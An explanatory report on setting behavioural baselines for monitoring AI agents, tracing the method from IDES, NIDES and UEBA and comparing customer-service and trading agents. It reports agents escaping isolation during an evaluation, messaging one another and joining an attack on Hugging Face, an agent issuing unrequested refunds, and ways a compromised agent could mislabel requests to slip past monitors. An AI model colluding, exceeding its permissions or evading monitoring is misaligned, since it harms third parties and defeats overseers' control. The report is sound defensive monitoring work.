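# Setting behavioural baselines for AI agents with little history

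## What a behavioural baseline is and how it is built for people

A behavioural baseline is a statistical description of how a person, device or program normally acts on a computer system. Monitoring software compares new activity with the baseline, and someone investigates if the difference is large enough. Security teams have built such baselines for employees and their machines since the 1980s. Organisations now also want them for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose actions, such as sending an email or placing an order, and then carry them out. But a newly deployed agent has little or no history, and agents with different jobs behave too differently to share one baseline. The vocabulary and most of the basic techniques for building baselines come from monitoring people.

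### One unusual download

Suppose the account of an employee in a company's accounts department downloads about 40 files from the shared drive on a working day, nearly all between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. One Tuesday at 2.40 a.m., the account signs in with the correct password and downloads 900. The employee has permission to read all of these files, so the access controls don't block the downloads. Only the number of files and the hour are unusual, and recognising that requires knowing what the account did before.

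The number of files and the hour are features, which are quantities the software records for each stretch of activity. The baseline summarises each feature's past values, for instance by their average and spread, or by the share of sessions that fell in each range. The score is a single number that measures how far new activity lies from the baseline, and the software raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. If the employee was finishing the year-end accounts from home, the alarm is a false alarm. If a thief with her password had taken 45 files at eleven in the morning, both features would have been ordinary and the software would have missed the theft.

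*The NIDES Statistical Component* (Javitz and Valdes, 1994) sets out one way for a monitoring system at SRI International, a Californian research institute, to compute a score. In simplified form, the software finds, for each feature, the share of past activity that was at least as extreme. It converts that share into the distance from zero that a standard normal variable would exceed equally often, so 5% becomes 1.96 and 100% becomes 0, with a ceiling of 4. It then squares these values and averages them across the features. Suppose the account had never downloaded so much (4, the ceiling), 1% of its past sessions fell at such an hour (2.58), and 40% involved folders at least as unusual as this one (0.84). The score is (16 + 6.63 + 0.71) / 3, or about 7.8, compared with around 1 for an ordinary session.

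A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but, as Lunt, Jagannathan and colleagues noted in *IDES* (1988), also catches fewer real intrusions. Javitz and Valdes derived their thresholds from past scores and tied each alert level to a false-alarm rate, so a security officer could ask, for example, to see only alerts at a level that averages three false ones a day. They pointed out that this rate can mean either the share of a normal user's log records that exceed the threshold or the chance that a normal user exceeds it at some point during a day. In a company of 2,000 people who each generate 1,000 records a day, a rate of one false alarm per thousand records produces an average of 2,000 false alarms a day. A 1% chance per user per day flags about 20 innocent employees a day, which is a workload that someone can plan for.

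### From audit trails to UEBA

The idea grew out of audit trails, the logs that computers already kept of who did what. According to *A Historical Perspective*, a textbook chapter on intrusion detection, James Anderson proposed in a 1980 report for a classified customer that these logs could reveal misuse. He suggested that an intruder using someone else's account could be detected by departures from that person's established pattern. Lunt and colleagues judged that he offered little against legitimate users who abuse their own privileges.

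Dorothy Denning turned the suggestion into a general design in *An Intrusion-Detection Model*, which she presented in 1986 and published as a journal article in 1987. Her model keeps a profile of each user's past activity, compares every new log record with the right profile, reports what does not fit and updates the profile. The design is not tied to any particular computer or type of attack, but it relies on the hypothesis that anyone who exploits a weakness in a computer system has to use the system abnormally. Lunt and colleagues adopted the same hypothesis for their own system. People also do unusual things for good reasons, which causes false alarms. The hypothesis is also open to doubt for a patient insider whose theft looks like normal work.

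SRI began building its Intrusion-Detection Expert System, IDES, with US Navy funding in 1985. The 1988 version that Lunt and colleagues describe computed 25 features for each user session, including processor time, session length, login location, commands used and number of errors. They judged users by the session, from login to logout, because behaviour varies too much from minute to minute, and a whole day of mostly normal work can hide a short burst of abnormal activity. Some features recorded names rather than amounts, such as which text editor the user opened. Each time a name came up, IDES added the negative natural logarithm of that name's share of past use. Opening an editor that accounted for half of past use added 0.69, while opening one that accounted for a thousandth added 6.9. IDES gave roughly the higher weight to any name missing from the profile.

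Anyone building a baseline must decide which activity to group together and how quickly to discount old data. IDES let administrators keep separate profiles for weekdays and weekends, because a single profile would cover such a wide range of behaviour that little would look unusual. Lunt and colleagues warned against splitting too finely, since each profile then receives less data and takes longer to become reliable. Every night IDES multiplied the weight of its older data by 0.9862, which halved that weight in 50 days. For the successor system, NIDES, Javitz and Valdes recommended a half-life of 30 days.

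Commercial products adopted the approach as user behaviour analytics (UBA) and later as user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA). IBM's *What is user and entity behavior analytics (UEBA)?* credits the research firm Gartner with introducing the longer name in 2015, and says that UBA tracked only people, while UEBA also covers servers, routers and other connected devices. Microsoft's *Understand behavioral analytics* describes the company's product as following Gartner's paradigm. Research systems had profiled more than people before these products did. IDES kept profiles of remote computers and of the monitored system as a whole in 1988, and SRI later tried NIDES on software applications.

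### How a current product works

Microsoft Sentinel, a widely sold security monitoring service, is a useful example because Microsoft documents its time windows. Sentinel builds baselines from logs of sign-ins, administrative activity in Microsoft's Azure cloud and Windows security events. Microsoft has also added records from other companies' services, including Amazon's and Google's clouds. IBM's description of UEBA in general includes more sources, such as firewalls, antivirus software and personnel systems, which can show that an employee has given notice.

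Sentinel uses these logs to build profiles of users, computers, network addresses and applications, as Microsoft explains in *Advanced threat detection with User and Entity Behavior Analytics (UEBA)*. Microsoft says it then compares activity with the user's own history, with the user's peers and with the organisation as a whole. For the download at 2.40 a.m., the first comparison shows whether this account has done such a thing before. The second covers her colleagues, and if half the accounts department was also downloading files that night, an audit deadline is a more likely explanation than theft. The third can show whether the action is rare across the whole company, as a first sign-in from a new country might be.

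The comparisons can also disagree in the other direction. Lunt and colleagues gave the example of a clerk whose behaviour is normal by his own past standards but unlike that of the average clerk. If someone has abused the system since their first day, abuse is normal for them, and only comparison with others will expose it. Lunt and colleagues also wanted group profiles for users who are too erratic or log in too seldom for a useful profile of their own. A new user has no history, so IDES started each one on a default profile, which could be that of a group, until enough activity had accumulated. The whole-system profile was used to detect patterns that no individual account would reveal, such as a rise in login attempts spread over many accounts.

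Any peer comparison needs a rule for who counts as a peer. Microsoft Sentinel ranks a user's 20 closest peers by shared membership of security groups and mailing lists, giving small groups more weight. This makes sense because two people on a six-person list probably do more similar work than two people on the all-staff list. The ranking depends on the company keeping its groups up to date.

Each comparison uses its own period of history. The windows below come from Microsoft's UEBA reference and from its list of anomaly rules, where most training periods run from 7 to 21 days.

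| What Sentinel flags as unusual | History it uses |
|---|---|
| An hour of email activity by an ordinary user | 7 days |
| An action that this user seldom performs | 10 days |
| The amount an account downloads over the company's remote-access connection | 14 days |
| The number of failed logins to an account | 21 days |
| An action that this user has never performed before | 180 days |
| An action that is uncommon among the user's peers | 180 days |

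This pattern makes sense because two weeks may be enough to learn how much someone usually downloads, but calling an action a "first" after two weeks would flag everything people do once a month. Even for download volume, though, a two-week window covers only ten working days. If none of them fell at the end of a quarter, an accountant's quarter-end downloads will look abnormal every time.

Sentinel scores each anomaly from 0 to 1, with higher scores for larger deviations. Microsoft cautions that an anomaly is not necessarily malicious or even suspicious in itself, and treats it as one input to an investigation. Its list of rules gives training periods but no false-alarm rates, so a buyer cannot tell from the list how well a 14-day baseline performs. Microsoft withdrew two rules in March 2026 because their results were of low quality, though both concerned suspicious domain names, not user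 behaviour.

### What the method takes for granted

To the extent that these methods work, they rely on some facts about employees. An account name refers to the same person for months or years, so records under that name belong together. Most people keep regular hours. Time-of-day features lose their value for those who don't, and Lunt and colleagues let administrators switch these features off for users who might log in at any hour. People's jobs also limit what they do, which makes one clerk's behaviour a fair guide to another's. Javitz and Valdes listed stable profiles, "sharply defined and restricted behavior" and a substantial difference between misuse and normal use among the conditions that favour statistical detection. They wrote that every statistical system will tend to do poorly without these conditions.

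The method also assumes that people change slowly. If an employee's downloads double over a year, a profile with a 30-day half-life will keep up. But if she moves to another department on Monday, half the weight in her profile will still come from her old job a month later, assuming she is about as active as before. In the meantime, her new colleagues' activity is a better guide to what is normal for her.

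Finally, a baseline needs enough history, and even people produce less of it than one might think. Javitz and Valdes considered recording how often each combination of actions occurs and flagging the rare ones. But a user with 100 commands and 1,000 files already has 100,000 possible pairs, and a few more features bring the total into the trillions. They remarked that collecting enough data would take longer than the user would stay in the job, and possibly longer than the user would live. They instead judged each feature separately and combined the results, which needs far less data but misses odd combinations. For example, if a user only runs command A on file B and command C on file D, this method would not detect an intruder who runs A on D and C on B.

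One of their trials, which monitored applications instead of people, is closer to the problem of agents. It had about 10 log records a day, compared with about 2,000 for each user at SRI, and each record described one complete use of an application. Javitz and Valdes reported that NIDES performed very well after small changes to its settings, though they were assessing their own system and added that nothing replaces a test in each new environment. The trial still suggests that a baseline can work on few records if each one is complete and the behaviour is narrow.

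An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a task by choosing actions one at a time, usually receiving the result of each before choosing the next. It acts through tool calls, which are requests that the surrounding software carries out, such as looking up an order or submitting a trade. A run is one complete unit of an agent's work and corresponds to a session in IDES. Agents with the same purpose, similar tools and similar authority form an agent type, much as clerks form a job category.

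Suppose a hypothetical customer-service agent handles 400 conversations a day, each counted as a run, and a hypothetical trading agent makes 20 portfolio decisions a day. Over the two weeks that Sentinel uses for downloads, the customer-service agent would accumulate 5,600 runs and the trading agent, with ten trading days, only 200. Neither has any runs at launch, and a new model or rewritten instructions can change either agent overnight, whereas employees seldom change that abruptly.

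## How agents differ from people as things to baseline

Baselines for employees rely on assumptions about identity, working hours and gradual change that hold less well, or not at all, for AI agents. But agents are easier to monitor in other ways, mainly because an organisation can run them as often as it likes and record everything they do.

### Which agent acted

Software often starts a new copy of an agent, called an instance, for each job and shuts it down afterwards. The customer-service agent may run as 400 instances a day, each lasting a few minutes. A separate baseline for each instance would contain only one run, so the monitoring team has to group records by something that outlasts the instance, such as the agent's name together with its model, instructions and tools.

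This only works if the logs record which agent each instance belonged to. In Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*, a software company's security chief gives the example of AI activity that lasts just 30 seconds on a virtual machine. A security team may see the network traffic but struggle to tell which agent produced it, especially if the agent existed for one job or ran several layers deep inside another process.

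Other agents exist for months but hardly ever run. Arrakis Security examined thousands of agents in its customers' systems over 12 weeks, and about 76% of the enabled agents had not run in the past 60 days, according to Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026). Many of these are probably abandoned, but some agents run monthly or quarterly. An agent that runs quarterly has only four runs after a year, and a 14-day window like Sentinel's would usually contain none of them.

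Credentials can also hide which agent acted, because many agents sign in with an employee's permissions. Suppose the employee in the accounts department asks an agent to reconcile a year of invoices overnight, and the agent uses her account to download 900 files at 2.40 a.m. The log would look the same after a theft. If the agent does this every week, large night-time downloads become normal for her account, and a thief with her password could take as many files without triggering an alarm. In a survey that the security company Aembit commissioned, 68% of organisations could not accurately tell agent activity from human activity, as ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* reports.

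Some agents in Arrakis's data could also delegate a task to another agent, which has its own credentials, and receive the output. A database log would then name only the second agent, though the first started the work. In a Salt Labs survey of more than 380 security and technology professionals, also covered by ITPro, only 12.5% said they could consistently trace an agent's complete path from instruction to outcome. Arrakis, Aembit and Salt all sell security products, so their exact percentages deserve some caution.

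### Hours and speed

A 3 a.m. sign-in may warrant review if it comes from an employee but may be routine for an agent. A security executive at Exabeam, which sells behavioural monitoring, makes this point in TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence* and adds that an agent can contact dozens of services within seconds during a single task. A threshold set for human activity would flag such an agent constantly.

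Time of day is still informative when it reflects the work. The trading agent should place no orders outside market hours, and the customer-service agent's traffic will follow its customers' day. Counting actions per run instead of per hour removes much of the effect of changing traffic. If the customer-service agent makes five tool calls per conversation, it makes 300 calls in an hour with 60 conversations and 25 in an hour with five, though it behaves the same way in both.

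An agent that works around the clock can also do more damage before anyone stops it. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) reports a survey by the security company Trellix, in which 600 chief information security officers said that detecting an insider incident takes about seven hours and responding takes another eight. In those 15 hours, the customer-service agent would handle 250 conversations if customers arrived evenly through the day and night.

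### The same request, different actions

The same agent can take different actions in response to the same request, because its language model usually draws each token, a small piece of text, at random from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at zero the software takes the most likely token. A different token early in a run can lead to a different search, which returns different results and changes the next step.

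Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, measured this with a simple research agent that could search for documents, retrieve one, or finish with an answer. Four models each attempted 200 questions ten times, for 8,000 runs in total. Mehta also had the models attempt 50 programming tasks five times each and recorded the number of steps.

| Model | Distinct action sequences in ten runs of a question | Average steps per programming task | Standard deviation of steps, as a share of the average |
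|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.3 | 53.3 | 17.7% |
| GPT-5 | 2.4 | 10.5 | 30.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.2 | 81.8 | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.2 | 27.9 | 68.9% |

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, looked at which parts of a run vary. Six models each performed 19 office tasks ten times. One task, for example, was to find an email and schedule a meeting with its sender. The tools were simulated and always returned the same result for the same input. To measure the similarity of two runs, Yagubyan counted the tool names one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one run's sequence into the other's, divided that count by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracted the result from 1. If one run looks up a customer, looks up the order, checks the refund policy and issues a refund, and another skips only the policy check, they differ by one deletion out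 of four, so their similarity is 0.75.

The tool sequences had an average similarity of 0.87. Arguments, the values an agent supplies with each call, such as a date or a search phrase, agreed less, at 0.69 on a similar scale. The final written answers matched exactly less than 5% of the time. Vague requests, such as "What should I focus on this week?", produced more variation than clear ones. Tool-sequence similarity was 0.79 for vague requests and 0.89 for clear ones, while argument similarity was 0.52 for vague requests and 0.72 for clear ones.

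These results suggest that tool choice is a steadier basis for a baseline than arguments or wording, at least for short tasks. Even the hard tasks averaged only three tool calls, and real tools would add more variation. Yagubyan calls the differences in arguments benign because they did not predict whether the agent completed the task correctly. Those differences still matter for security, since a refund to a fraudster's account may differ from a proper refund only in its arguments.

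Some familiar features are also unstable in agents. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026), ten repeats of the same programming task differed widely in how much text the model processed, and even more in how many files it read. File counts, which helped detect the night-time download, may therefore be a poor guide to a coding agent's behaviour.

Some of this variation accompanies errors. Mehta found that the models answered 82–87% of questions correctly when they followed at most two sequences, but 41–65% when they followed four or more. Hard questions probably explain much of the gap, since they cause both variation and errors. A monitor that looks for unusual sequences will therefore flag agents that are struggling with a task as well as compromised ones.

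Mehta and Yagubyan used models from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones also vary. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including some from April and May 2026, on 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks and 165 general research tasks, running each task five times. Agents chose similar types of action from run to run but varied more in the order they took them. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The paper suggests that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task.

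Turning off random sampling by setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee identical runs, because rounding in the calculations and the way a server batches requests can still change the output. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that repeats often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and that the share of tasks solved varied between repeats even at temperature zero. The setting can still help. When Mehta repeated 20 questions five times at temperature zero, Claude and Gemini followed one sequence per question, while GPT-5 averaged 1.4 and Llama 2.3. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) adds that if an agent uses a live database or search index, a repeat is a different experiment unless someone freezes those inputs.

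How much an agent's behaviour varies also depends on the step. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) restarted a coding agent from points midway through recorded runs and found that some decisions remained random while others were effectively fixed. A departure at a fixed step is stronger evidence that something has changed than one at a random step, and rarity weighting like that in IDES would give it a higher score.

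Averages over many runs vary much less than single runs do. In *AgentLens* (2026), 16 of 32 test scenarios passed in some of five identical runs and failed in others, yet the overall quality score averaged 67.3 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 0.9. Those figures describe results, but the same arithmetic applies to a baseline of actions. If an agent handles 400 conversations a day and 10% normally end in a refund, chance alone gives the daily share a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. If the trading agent makes 20 decisions a day and normally takes a certain action in 10% of them, the standard deviation is 6.7 points.

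### One update, many agents

Replacing an agent's model can greatly change how it behaves. In Mehta's programming tasks, Gemini 3 Pro averaged nearly eight times as many steps as GPT-5 with the same surrounding software. If a company switched from GPT-5 to Gemini 3 Pro on such tasks overnight, most runs would look far too long by the old baseline, even if nothing was wrong.

Changing an agent's model can change the spread of its results as well as the average. In *EvoWeb* (2026), which tests agents that build web applications, the standard deviation of scores over three repeats was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for two other Claude models. Three repeats give only a rough estimate. If a company moved from a stable model to a more variable one, a threshold based on the old spread would produce many more false alarms.

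An agent can change without notice. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) tested coding agents on models hosted by outside companies. They fixed the agents' versions and the models' names, but point out that the provider can still change the underlying build at any time.

Many agents run on the same few models, so one update can shift many baselines on the same day. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran each of three agents 52 times on one model and 52 times on a larger model from the same family. The agents had to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and the results were scored on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The larger model raised the average score by 0.0091, which was clearly more than chance but less than the standard deviation between identical runs. One agent, pi, gained 0.0152, noticeably more than the other two, but that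 difference was no longer clear on flights from a later year.

This experiment measured the quality of results in a planned test. There seem to be no published measurements of many deployed agents changing their actions on the same day, but the mechanism is simple enough that anyone comparing agents with each other should allow for it.

Shared updates make agents poor controls for one another. When many employees do the same unusual thing, there is often an innocent explanation, such as an audit. But if twenty customer-service agents start approving more refunds on the same day, the cause may be a fault in the model they share. A peer comparison raises no alarm because the agents still resemble one another. Comparing each agent with its own history could raise twenty alarms for the same event.

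A set of such peers also provides less information than the same number of independent agents would. If the daily figures of *n* agents have the same variance and a pairwise correlation of *ρ*, their average is only as reliable as an average over *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent agents. With 20 peers and a correlation of 0.5, this is 20 / 10.5, or about 1.9 independent agents.

Subtracting the peers' average change would remove only part of the problem, because an update can affect some agents more than others, as pi's larger gain suggests. If refunds rise by two percentage points among the peers and by five for one agent, the extra three points could come from an attack or from how that agent's instructions interact with the new model. Agents on a different model are a better control for the update because it does not affect them.

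Agents can also influence one another directly. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have worked in isolation during a security evaluation found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to Help Net Security's account of an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In its recorded reasoning, one agent cited its peers' participation. Since about 58% of the group took part, comparing an attacking agent with the group would have made it look typical.

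### What agents make easier

Before launch, a company can give an agent the same request fifty times under the same conditions, which it can't do with a new employee. Yagubyan suggests using these repeats to establish a reference sequence of tool calls for each type of task.

An agent's purpose is also, in principle, available in writing. Its instructions, tools and permissions describe what it is for, so a reviewer can judge some actions without any history. For example, if the customer-service agent's job involves only orders and refunds, an attempt to open the payroll system is suspicious even on the agent's first day. In practice, the documentation is often missing. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that only 59% of organisations have clear documentation of their agents' purpose. Even good instructions may not describe what the agent does.

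Finally, the software that carries out an agent's tool calls can record every request, argument and result, along with the assignment that led to them. Logs of human activity seldom include the assignment, which Help Net Security says helps explain whether there was a reason to open a file. Monitoring agents should also raise fewer privacy problems than monitoring employees, because an agent has no private life to protect, though its logs may contain customers' personal data. In the Trellix survey, 46% of respondents named privacy, legal and compliance limits as a barrier to detecting insider incidents. However, many companies do not seem to log everything they could, since only 12.5% can consistently trace an agent's path.

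### Whether agents are more predictable than people

One view is that agents should be easier to baseline than employees because most have a single job and a limited set of tools. Agents do not change departments or work late before a holiday. A narrow agent also nearly meets Javitz and Valdes's conditions for statistical detection.

The Exabeam executive broadly takes the opposing view in TechRadar, arguing that people are creatures of habit while agents choose their own way to complete a task. In the Salt Labs survey, 77% of respondents said their agents chain actions across other agents, tools and software interfaces in sequences that no single team designed in advance.

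The experiments with repeated runs suggest that the first view is right for agents with specialised tools and clear tasks, and the second for agents with general tools and open-ended tasks. Yagubyan's clear requests produced more consistent actions than the vague ones. Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability, which includes consistency, improved moderately over 24 months of model releases on customer-service tasks but hardly at all on general research tasks. They suggest that consistent behaviour is easier on more structured tasks, but say that differences in difficulty or in the test itself may also contribute.

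A customer-service agent with ten tools and a written refund procedure should be fairly predictable. An agent with a web browser and a command line, which lets it run almost any program, is much less predictable. A trading agent falls between the two. It may check prices, assess risk and place an order in the same sequence every time, while the size and direction of its trades change with the market.

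None of these experiments had people repeat the same tasks, so they do not show whether agents are more predictable than people overall. The answer may also depend on the period observed. Over a month, an agent with one job probably does fewer kinds of things than an employee, but it may vary more in how it handles a particular request. Any predictability also lasts only until the agent's model, instructions or tools change.

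### Programs as a closer ancestor

If a narrow agent resembles a computer program more than a person, methods for profiling programs may suit it better. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Stephanie Forrest and colleagues profiled programs by their system calls, which are requests to the operating system, for instance to open a file. They recorded the calls that programs such as the mail server sendmail made in normal use and listed the short sequences that occurred. They then counted the sequences in new activity that were not on the list. An attacker who takes over a program usually makes it behave abnormally, which tends to produce new sequences.

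The method transfers easily to tool calls. If the customer-service agent normally looks up the customer, looks up the order, checks the refund policy and issues a refund, the list of three-call sequences contains "customer, order, policy" and "order, policy, refund". A run that skips the policy check produces "customer, order, refund", which is not on the list. The method does not rely on working hours or colleagues. Testers can also generate normal data in advance, as Forrest et al. did by sending artificial messages through sendmail.

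But a conventional program's code fixes which sequences of calls can occur, so a list of normal ones should eventually stop growing. A language model can produce a new but legitimate sequence at any time. Mehta's agents followed two to four sequences for a single question, and a customer-service agent receives thousands of different requests. Comparing short sequences reduces the problem, because two long runs can differ and still share most of their three-call sequences.

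A list of call names also omits arguments, so a refund of £5,000 looks the same as one of £50. It shows very little about an agent that does everything through one general tool. The agents in Mehta's programming tasks could act only through a command line, so such a list would show just the number of steps they took. A monitor would have to examine the commands themselves.

Program profiling is the closer precedent for agents with a fixed set of specialised tools. Methods for profiling people are still useful when an agent works with an employee's permissions, because the reviewer has to judge whether that employee would normally want the data. These methods can also handle amounts, such as the size of a refund or the number of records in a download, which a list of call sequences does not capture.

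### What security teams report

Security teams differ in how well they say they can baseline agents. IT Brew reports that in November 2026 Abnormal AI published a survey of 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. Abnormal AI commissioned the survey and sells behavioural security products, so it has an interest in the results. According to the company, 46% of respondents called their organisation not at all effective at establishing what is normal for AI agents. About two in five called theirs very or extremely effective, which leaves about one in seven in between.

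Some of the other answers are hard to reconcile. IT Brew reports that 87% of respondents described behavioural baselining as mostly or comprehensively operational in their organisation. But according to Help Net Security, 76.2% maintain baselines for user sign-ins and only about half do so for AI agents. About 72% said they were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human identities, which include agents and automated accounts, than from people, yet baselines for these identities were less common than for user sign-ins.

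Part of the explanation may be that the questions covered different things. An automated account that runs the same backup every night is easy to monitor, and respondents may have had such accounts in mind when answering about non-human identities. The two in five who rated themselves highly on agents may also come mostly from the half that maintain agent baselines, though the published figures do not show this. Respondents were rating their own organisations, so their answers are weak evidence of whether the baselines detect anything.

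Respondents most often named false positives and the difficulty of defining normal activity as obstacles to wider use of baselines. Patricia Titus, a security executive at Abnormal AI, told IT Brew that current detection tools tend to focus on human behaviour and that many organisations lack a good inventory of their agents. She recommends that they identify every agent and give each one an owner responsible for establishing what is normal for it.

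## Choosing what to measure for each type of agent

Setting a baseline for an agent starts with deciding which features to record. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, guidance for Amazon's cloud customers, warns that generic thresholds raise false alarms or miss real problems because normal patterns differ so much between types of agent. It suggests counting outgoing emails and retrievals across customers for a support agent, but code commits and executed commands for a coding agent. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* lists measures that suit most agents, including how often an agent selects each tool and how often it escalates to a person.

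A good feature changes little while the agent works properly and a lot when something goes wrong. These requirements can conflict. An agent's choice of tools is steadier than the arguments it passes to them, but sometimes only the arguments distinguish a fraudulent refund from a proper one. Comparing arguments word for word would raise constant alarms, so a reasonable compromise is to extract a few numbers from them, such as the refund amount or order size.

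### Two profiles side by side

The table below lists four features for each of the two hypothetical agents. A heavy-tailed amount has mostly small values and a few very large ones. A single large value can distort the average, so percentiles describe the amount better. The third column lists the circumstances that should match when someone compares new activity with old.

| Agent and feature | Unit and expected shape | Circumstances to match | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss |
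|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service: tool mix | Share of calls that go to each tool | Reason for contact, model, instructions | Someone reads a sample of ordinary conversations | A faulty update affects every conversation until someone notices |
| Customer service: refunds | Share of conversations; heavy-tailed amount in pounds | Reason for contact, product, refund policy | A customer waits for money they are owed | The company pays refunds it does not owe |
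| Customer service: escalations to a person | Share of conversations | Reason for contact, staffing hours | A supervisor investigates a busy day | Staff get too many cases, or customers who need a person never reach one |
| Customer service: customer records opened | Count per conversation, nearly always 0 or 1 | Reason for contact, type of account | The agent pauses on a legitimate query about a shared account | Customers' personal data leaks |
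| Trading: order size | Heavy-tailed amount, as a percentage of the portfolio | Risk setting, strategy, asset | A sound trade waits while the price moves | One trade loses more than the owner can accept |
| Trading: orders and cancellations | Count per minute, usually 0 | Schedule, strategy, market hours | The agent stops while it holds a position that needs adjusting | A loop places thousands of orders before anyone intervenes |
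| Trading: position and concentration | Share of the portfolio in the largest asset | Strategy, assets available | Someone reduces a position that the strategy allows | A fall in one asset destroys much of the portfolio |
| Trading: activity relative to market volatility | Share of decisions that lead to a trade, in calm and in volatile markets | Strategy, volatility before the decision | The agent stops just when prices are moving | The agent trades heavily for no reason, or fails to react to a crash |

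An escalation rate means little without knowing the agent's job and what counts as an escalation. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,069 chats that an agent handled on Alibaba's shopping site in August 2024. People took over in 65% of them. In 44.1% of the chats, monitoring software detected a request beyond the agent's abilities, in 8.6% it detected a frustrated or doubtful customer, and in 12.3% a supervisor stepped in first. Escalations for frustration tended to come late in the chat, while the others came much earlier. If escalations for frustration doubled, the total would rise from 65% to about 74%. A busy week might cause the same rise, so a team that records only the total could miss the change. The team should therefore log the reason for each escalation and when in the chat it happened.

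The definition matters just as much. Airbnb redesigned its support agent so that escalating became a separate tool call instead of something the model might write in a reply. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of replies the company classed as hard escalations fell from 5.60% to 3.08%, and soft escalations fell from 9.56% to 2.49%. But the number of customers handed over to staff stayed roughly the same, so a baseline of transfers would have shown almost none of the large change recorded by a baseline of the agent's replies. For some agents, a transfer is the intended outcome. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes one that questions customers and then routes them to the right place.

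Refunds should be a separate feature because a fault that increases them may not show up in other features. In a demonstration in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), a service agent had a memory in which refunds had satisfied customers 99.5% of the time and the other actions 10% of the time or less. The agent then gave refunds that customers had not requested. Few customers complain about unrequested refunds, so satisfaction scores would not reveal this fault and might improve.

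There seem to be no published figures for how many customer records a deployed agent opens per conversation. The daily average is probably the wrong summary. If the customer-service agent opens one record in each of 399 conversations and 200 in another, the average rises only from 1 to about 1.5, though someone may have extracted 200 customers' data. Counting the conversations in which the agent opens more than three records would expose the problem.

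Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed record of trading agents in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, which analyses two fleets that their own company ran. In the newer fleet, users configured agents to trade on the Hyperliquid exchange between June and August 2026, mostly with simulated money at live prices. The agents took 231,638 turns and produced 14,596 fills (executed orders). Roughly 100 agents were active at a time over 69 days, so each averaged about 34 turns and two fills per day. At the same ratio, the hypothetical trading agent's 20 daily decisions would produce just over one trade. After two weeks and 200 decisions, its baseline for order size would therefore contain only about a dozen values.

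The other fleet shows that some features belong to the group and not the individual agent. Over 21 days in February and March 2026, about 3,500 agents traded speculative tokens with real money, making about 300,000 transactions in total, or ten a minute. On 1 March, 1,544 of them bought the same token within an hour, with a peak of 441 purchases in one minute. Each agent could act only about once every five minutes, so a limit on each agent's order rate would not have triggered. A company with many trading agents also needs to count their combined orders.

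The right unit also helps show whether a burst of activity is a problem. Suppose the two hypothetical agents each make 300 tool calls in ten minutes. The customer-service agent is handling 60 conversations because a courier has just announced a delay. Its calls per minute are far above average, but each conversation involves the usual five calls, mix of tools and number of records opened. The trading agent usually makes ten calls per decision and 200 a day, so it has exceeded a full day's activity in ten minutes, probably because it is stuck in a loop or someone has taken control of it. Paying out £20,000 in ten minutes, however, may be routine for the trading agent but would be alarming if the customer-service agent did it through refunds.

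### Comparing like with like

Comparing an agent's behaviour only with its past behaviour in similar circumstances, which statisticians call conditioning, prevents a change in the agent's work from looking like a change in the agent. Suppose that 10% of the customer-service agent's conversations concern damaged goods. It gives refunds in 55% of those and in 5% of the rest, so 10% of all conversations end in a refund. Then a bad batch of products raises the share of conversations about damaged goods to 30%. The agent treats each kind of request as before, but the overall refund share rises to 20%. With 400 conversations a day, a daily share of 20% is nearly seven standard deviations above the usual 10%. Comparing damaged-goods conversations only with earlier ones of the same kind avoids this false alarm.

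The information used for matching should come from outside the agent if possible. If the agent records the reason for contact, a faulty or compromised agent can label every request as damaged goods, and its extra refunds will look normal. Delivery records or the menu option the customer chose are harder for the agent to distort.

For a trading agent, the information must also have been available when the agent acted. Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026), in *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, studied four agents that their company runs. They classed each day's volatility as low, medium or high by comparing the previous 30 days with all earlier periods. They matched each trade with the previous day's label, because a day's own label depends on a closing price that nobody knows when the trade begins. Only 34 of the 208 days were highly volatile.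 A separate baseline for volatile markets would therefore have had little data after nearly seven months, and would have gained none during long calm periods.

It also helps to check that a circumstance affects the feature before splitting a baseline by it. Barton and colleagues divided 6,400 closed positions held by trading agents into six groups by price volatility. The median leverage, the size of a position relative to the money backing it, was 5.0 in every group, although volatility was 5.7 times as high in the most volatile group as in the least. The user's risk setting mattered more, with each step on its five-point scale raising leverage by about 0.43. Stable differences between agents accounted for 60% of the variation. Splitting a leverage baseline by risk setting would therefore have helped, but splitting it by volatility would have left less data for each baseline with no benefit.

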